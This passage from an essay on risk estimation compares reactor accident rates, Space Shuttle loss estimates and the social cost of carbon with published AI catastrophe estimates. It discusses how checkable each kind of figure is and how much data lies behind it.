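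### Counting the accidents

The world's reactors have now run long enough to check such figures, but the answer depends on what counts as an accident. The physicist Suvrat Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, counted eight commercial reactors with serious fuel melting by the end of 2012, including three at Fukushima in Japan. A chapter called *General Conclusions* has a longer list. The industry's tally, in the World Nuclear Association's *Safety of Nuclear Power Reactors*, has only three "significant accidents", counting Fukushima as one.

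| Count | Accidents | Reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| *General Conclusions* | 11 | 14,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Raju | 8 | 15,247 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Raju, with Fukushima as one accident | 6 | 15,247 | 1 in 2,500 |
| World Nuclear Association | 3 | over 20,000 | about 1 in 6,700 |

All four rates are higher than one in 10,000, and three are at least eight times the 1975 estimate. That estimate covered only American water-cooled reactors, though. By 2012, commercial plants in the US had one core melt in roughly 4,000 reactor-years. If the true rate was one in 20,000, there was an 18% chance of at least one melt by then, so the American record is compatible with Rasmussen's figure, but also with a rate several times higher.

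Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* argues that counts of past core-damage events exaggerate today's risk, because many of the events happened early on or in experimental reactors. Estimates from the early 2000s put the rate of core damage at one in 20,000 to one in 50,000. Later, at Fukushima, a tsunami disabled 12 of 13 backup generators. If each generator had a one-in-ten chance of failing in a year and they failed independently, the chance of losing exactly 12 would be about one in 85 billion.

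Manufacturers' figures fit the record much worse. Raju collected estimates for three designs on offer to India, which ranged from one in 1.4 million to one in 10 million per reactor-year. If all the world's reactors had been as safe as the least optimistic estimate, the chance of at least one core-damage accident by 2012 would have been 1%. The manufacturers can fairly reply that they were describing new designs, which had hardly run, but Raju allowed for safety improving exponentially over time and still couldn't reconcile the figures with the record. This is strong evidence that such calculations tend to underestimate the risk, but weaker evidence about any one new reactor.

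### The Space Shuttle

NASA had tried the same methods in the 1960s. According to Bartel, it backed away because the numbers were so uncertain, at about the time the nuclear industry was adopting the methods. But other people still needed a failure rate for the Shuttle. The launch range's safety officer had to consider whether the Shuttle should carry explosives to destroy it if it went off course, and planners needed to know the risk of launching space probes with plutonium on board.

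In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger disaster, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle and its crew at roughly one in 100 per flight, while managers put it at one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he noted, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose one.

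The engineers' estimate was closer to the evidence. The range safety officer had found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 launches of solid-fuel rockets, or about one in 25, and thought that great care might bring this down to one in 100. NASA officials assumed that the Shuttle was as safe as it needed to be. They replied that those rockets had no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0".

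NASA launched Challenger after an argument about whether rubber seals would work in the cold, not because of the one in 100,000 figure. But a risk that low was consistent with inviting a schoolteacher to fly. The previous 24 flights had all returned safely. By the rule of three, that record showed with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about one in eight, though it was easy to take it as proof of the much lower figure.

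NASA resumed calculating risks after the accident, and its estimates over the next dozen years were mostly between one in 80 and one in 250. In 2003 it lost a second Shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of foam damaged the wing during launch. By the last flight in 2011, it had lost two Shuttles in 135 flights, or one in 67. The chance of at least two losses in that many flights was about 39% if the engineers' estimate of one in 100 was right, and about one in a million if the managers' estimate was right.

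Even the engineers were probably too optimistic about the early years. NASA analysts reassessed the whole programme near its end and estimated the risk at about one in 10 for the first flights and one in 90 for the last. The risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody dealt with the main dangers until the accidents exposed them.

Some of the later calculations were useful even though nobody could check the total risk figure. In 1990 the engineers Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that about 15% of the Shuttle's heat-shield tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure. Inspectors could use that to decide which tiles to check first. The estimate also included damage from debris hitting the tiles at launch, but the debris that destroyed Columbia hit a different part of the heat shield.

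### The social cost of carbon

The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the harm from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide. Although it isn't a probability, it reduces a wide range of possible futures to one number, which officials use in cost-benefit calculations as they would a risk figure. In 2007 a US appeals court rejected a fuel-economy rule whose cost-benefit analysis included no benefit from lower carbon emissions. The court accepted that estimates varied but said the value was "certainly not zero".

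In 2010, a working group of US agencies estimated the economic damage from emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, using three models that academics had built. Each model calculated the world's economic losses from climate change over the next three centuries, then recalculated them with an extra tonne of emissions. The group ran the models many thousands of times with different assumptions and published several values, but the central one got most of the attention. By the end of Barack Obama's presidency, it was about $50 for a tonne emitted in 2020.

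During Donald Trump's first term, the official social cost of carbon fell to between $1 and $7 per ton. Officials used the same three models as before but counted only damage within the United States and gave less weight to future damage. Joe Biden's administration went back to about $50, and in 2023 its Environmental Protection Agency adopted $190, based on newer research on damage and a lower discount rate. In 2025 the second Trump administration disbanded the working group and told agencies to avoid putting a value on carbon unless the law required it.

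The discount rate, which is how much less a dollar of harm counts for each year it lies in the future, can change the estimated value of preventing a tonne of emissions more than any discovery about the climate. At 2% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now is worth $138 today. At 3% it is worth $52, and at 7% just over $1. A rule that cost $300 million and prevented 10 million tonnes of emissions would be worthwhile if each tonne were valued above $30, so it would have passed a cost-benefit test under Obama and failed one under Trump.

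The economist Robert Pindyck argued in 2013 that economic models of climate change were close to useless for judging policy, because they gave a false impression of knowledge and precision. The modeller chooses the discount rate. Scientists don't know exactly how much the planet will warm, and the formulas that turn a large rise in temperature into lost income have almost no theory or data behind them. The models also provide little information about a climate catastrophe, which Pindyck considers the main reason to act. He supports a carbon tax, and would ask experts directly how likely the worst outcomes are and how bad they would be. That would bring back the difficulties of choosing experts and combining their answers.

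In reply, the modeller John Weyant argued that the models are mainly useful for comparing policies and finding out which assumptions matter. The economists Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock added that agencies have to use some value, and that a model at least lets other people see the assumptions and improve them.

Pindyck is right that nobody should treat the social cost of carbon as a measurement. The modellers are right that without it, regulators would still have to approve or reject each rule, and someone would make the same assumptions in private. In 2017 the US National Academies recommended splitting the calculation into parts, so that climate scientists could review the climate part and economists the damage part. The 2023 estimate broadly followed that advice. Outsiders can also find out why the figure fell from $50 to $7, whereas two people whose p(doom) figures are 14% and 2% can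 seldom explain the difference so exactly. As with a budget score from the CBO, a common value makes agencies treat similar rules alike, but this one has changed with each administration.

### How AI compares

Rasmussen's estimate may have been wrong by a factor of ten, and the Shuttle managers' by a factor of more than 1,000. Other people could also examine Rasmussen's calculation, find the weak inputs and keep the sound ones, whereas the managers' figure had no calculation behind it.

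Some AI risk estimates are published with at least part of their working. SaferAI, which cites the nuclear study WASH-1400 as its precedent, has published its scenarios and inputs, and Saeri and colleagues published their panel's answers. Most p(doom) figures come with no working. Publication does not guarantee that others can check a figure, because Lewis and colleagues found WASH-1400 so hard to follow that proper review was nearly impossible.

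Independent review came late in both engineering cases. It came three years after the reactor study was published and, for the Shuttle, after seven people had died. Its effects depended on who had to respond to it. Lewis's group had a year, a formal brief and members with a wide range of views on nuclear safety, and the NRC had to answer it in front of Congress. The AI Office's contractors may eventually do similar work in Europe. For now, AI developers publish so few numerical risk estimates that a group like Lewis's would have little to review.

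The largest difference between estimating reactor risk and AI risk is the data. Rasmussen's team could estimate the chance of a reactor accident because a reactor is made of parts such as pumps and valves, and engineers had seen thousands of similar parts fail. An AI model has no parts of this kind, as Touzet and colleagues point out, so there are no failure rates to look up.

Reactors of one design may run for decades, so last year's experience applies to next year's risk. AI companies replace their models within months, so a clean record soon goes out of date. Counting failures in things that change more slowly, such as identity checks, monitoring systems and the ways criminals get into companies, could help estimate AI risk, as pump records did for reactors.

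Evidence about larger harms also accumulates more slowly than evidence about something like fraud. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel puts the chance of an AI event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage at a little under 4% a year. Even if that is right, there is about a two-in-three chance that the next ten years will pass without one.
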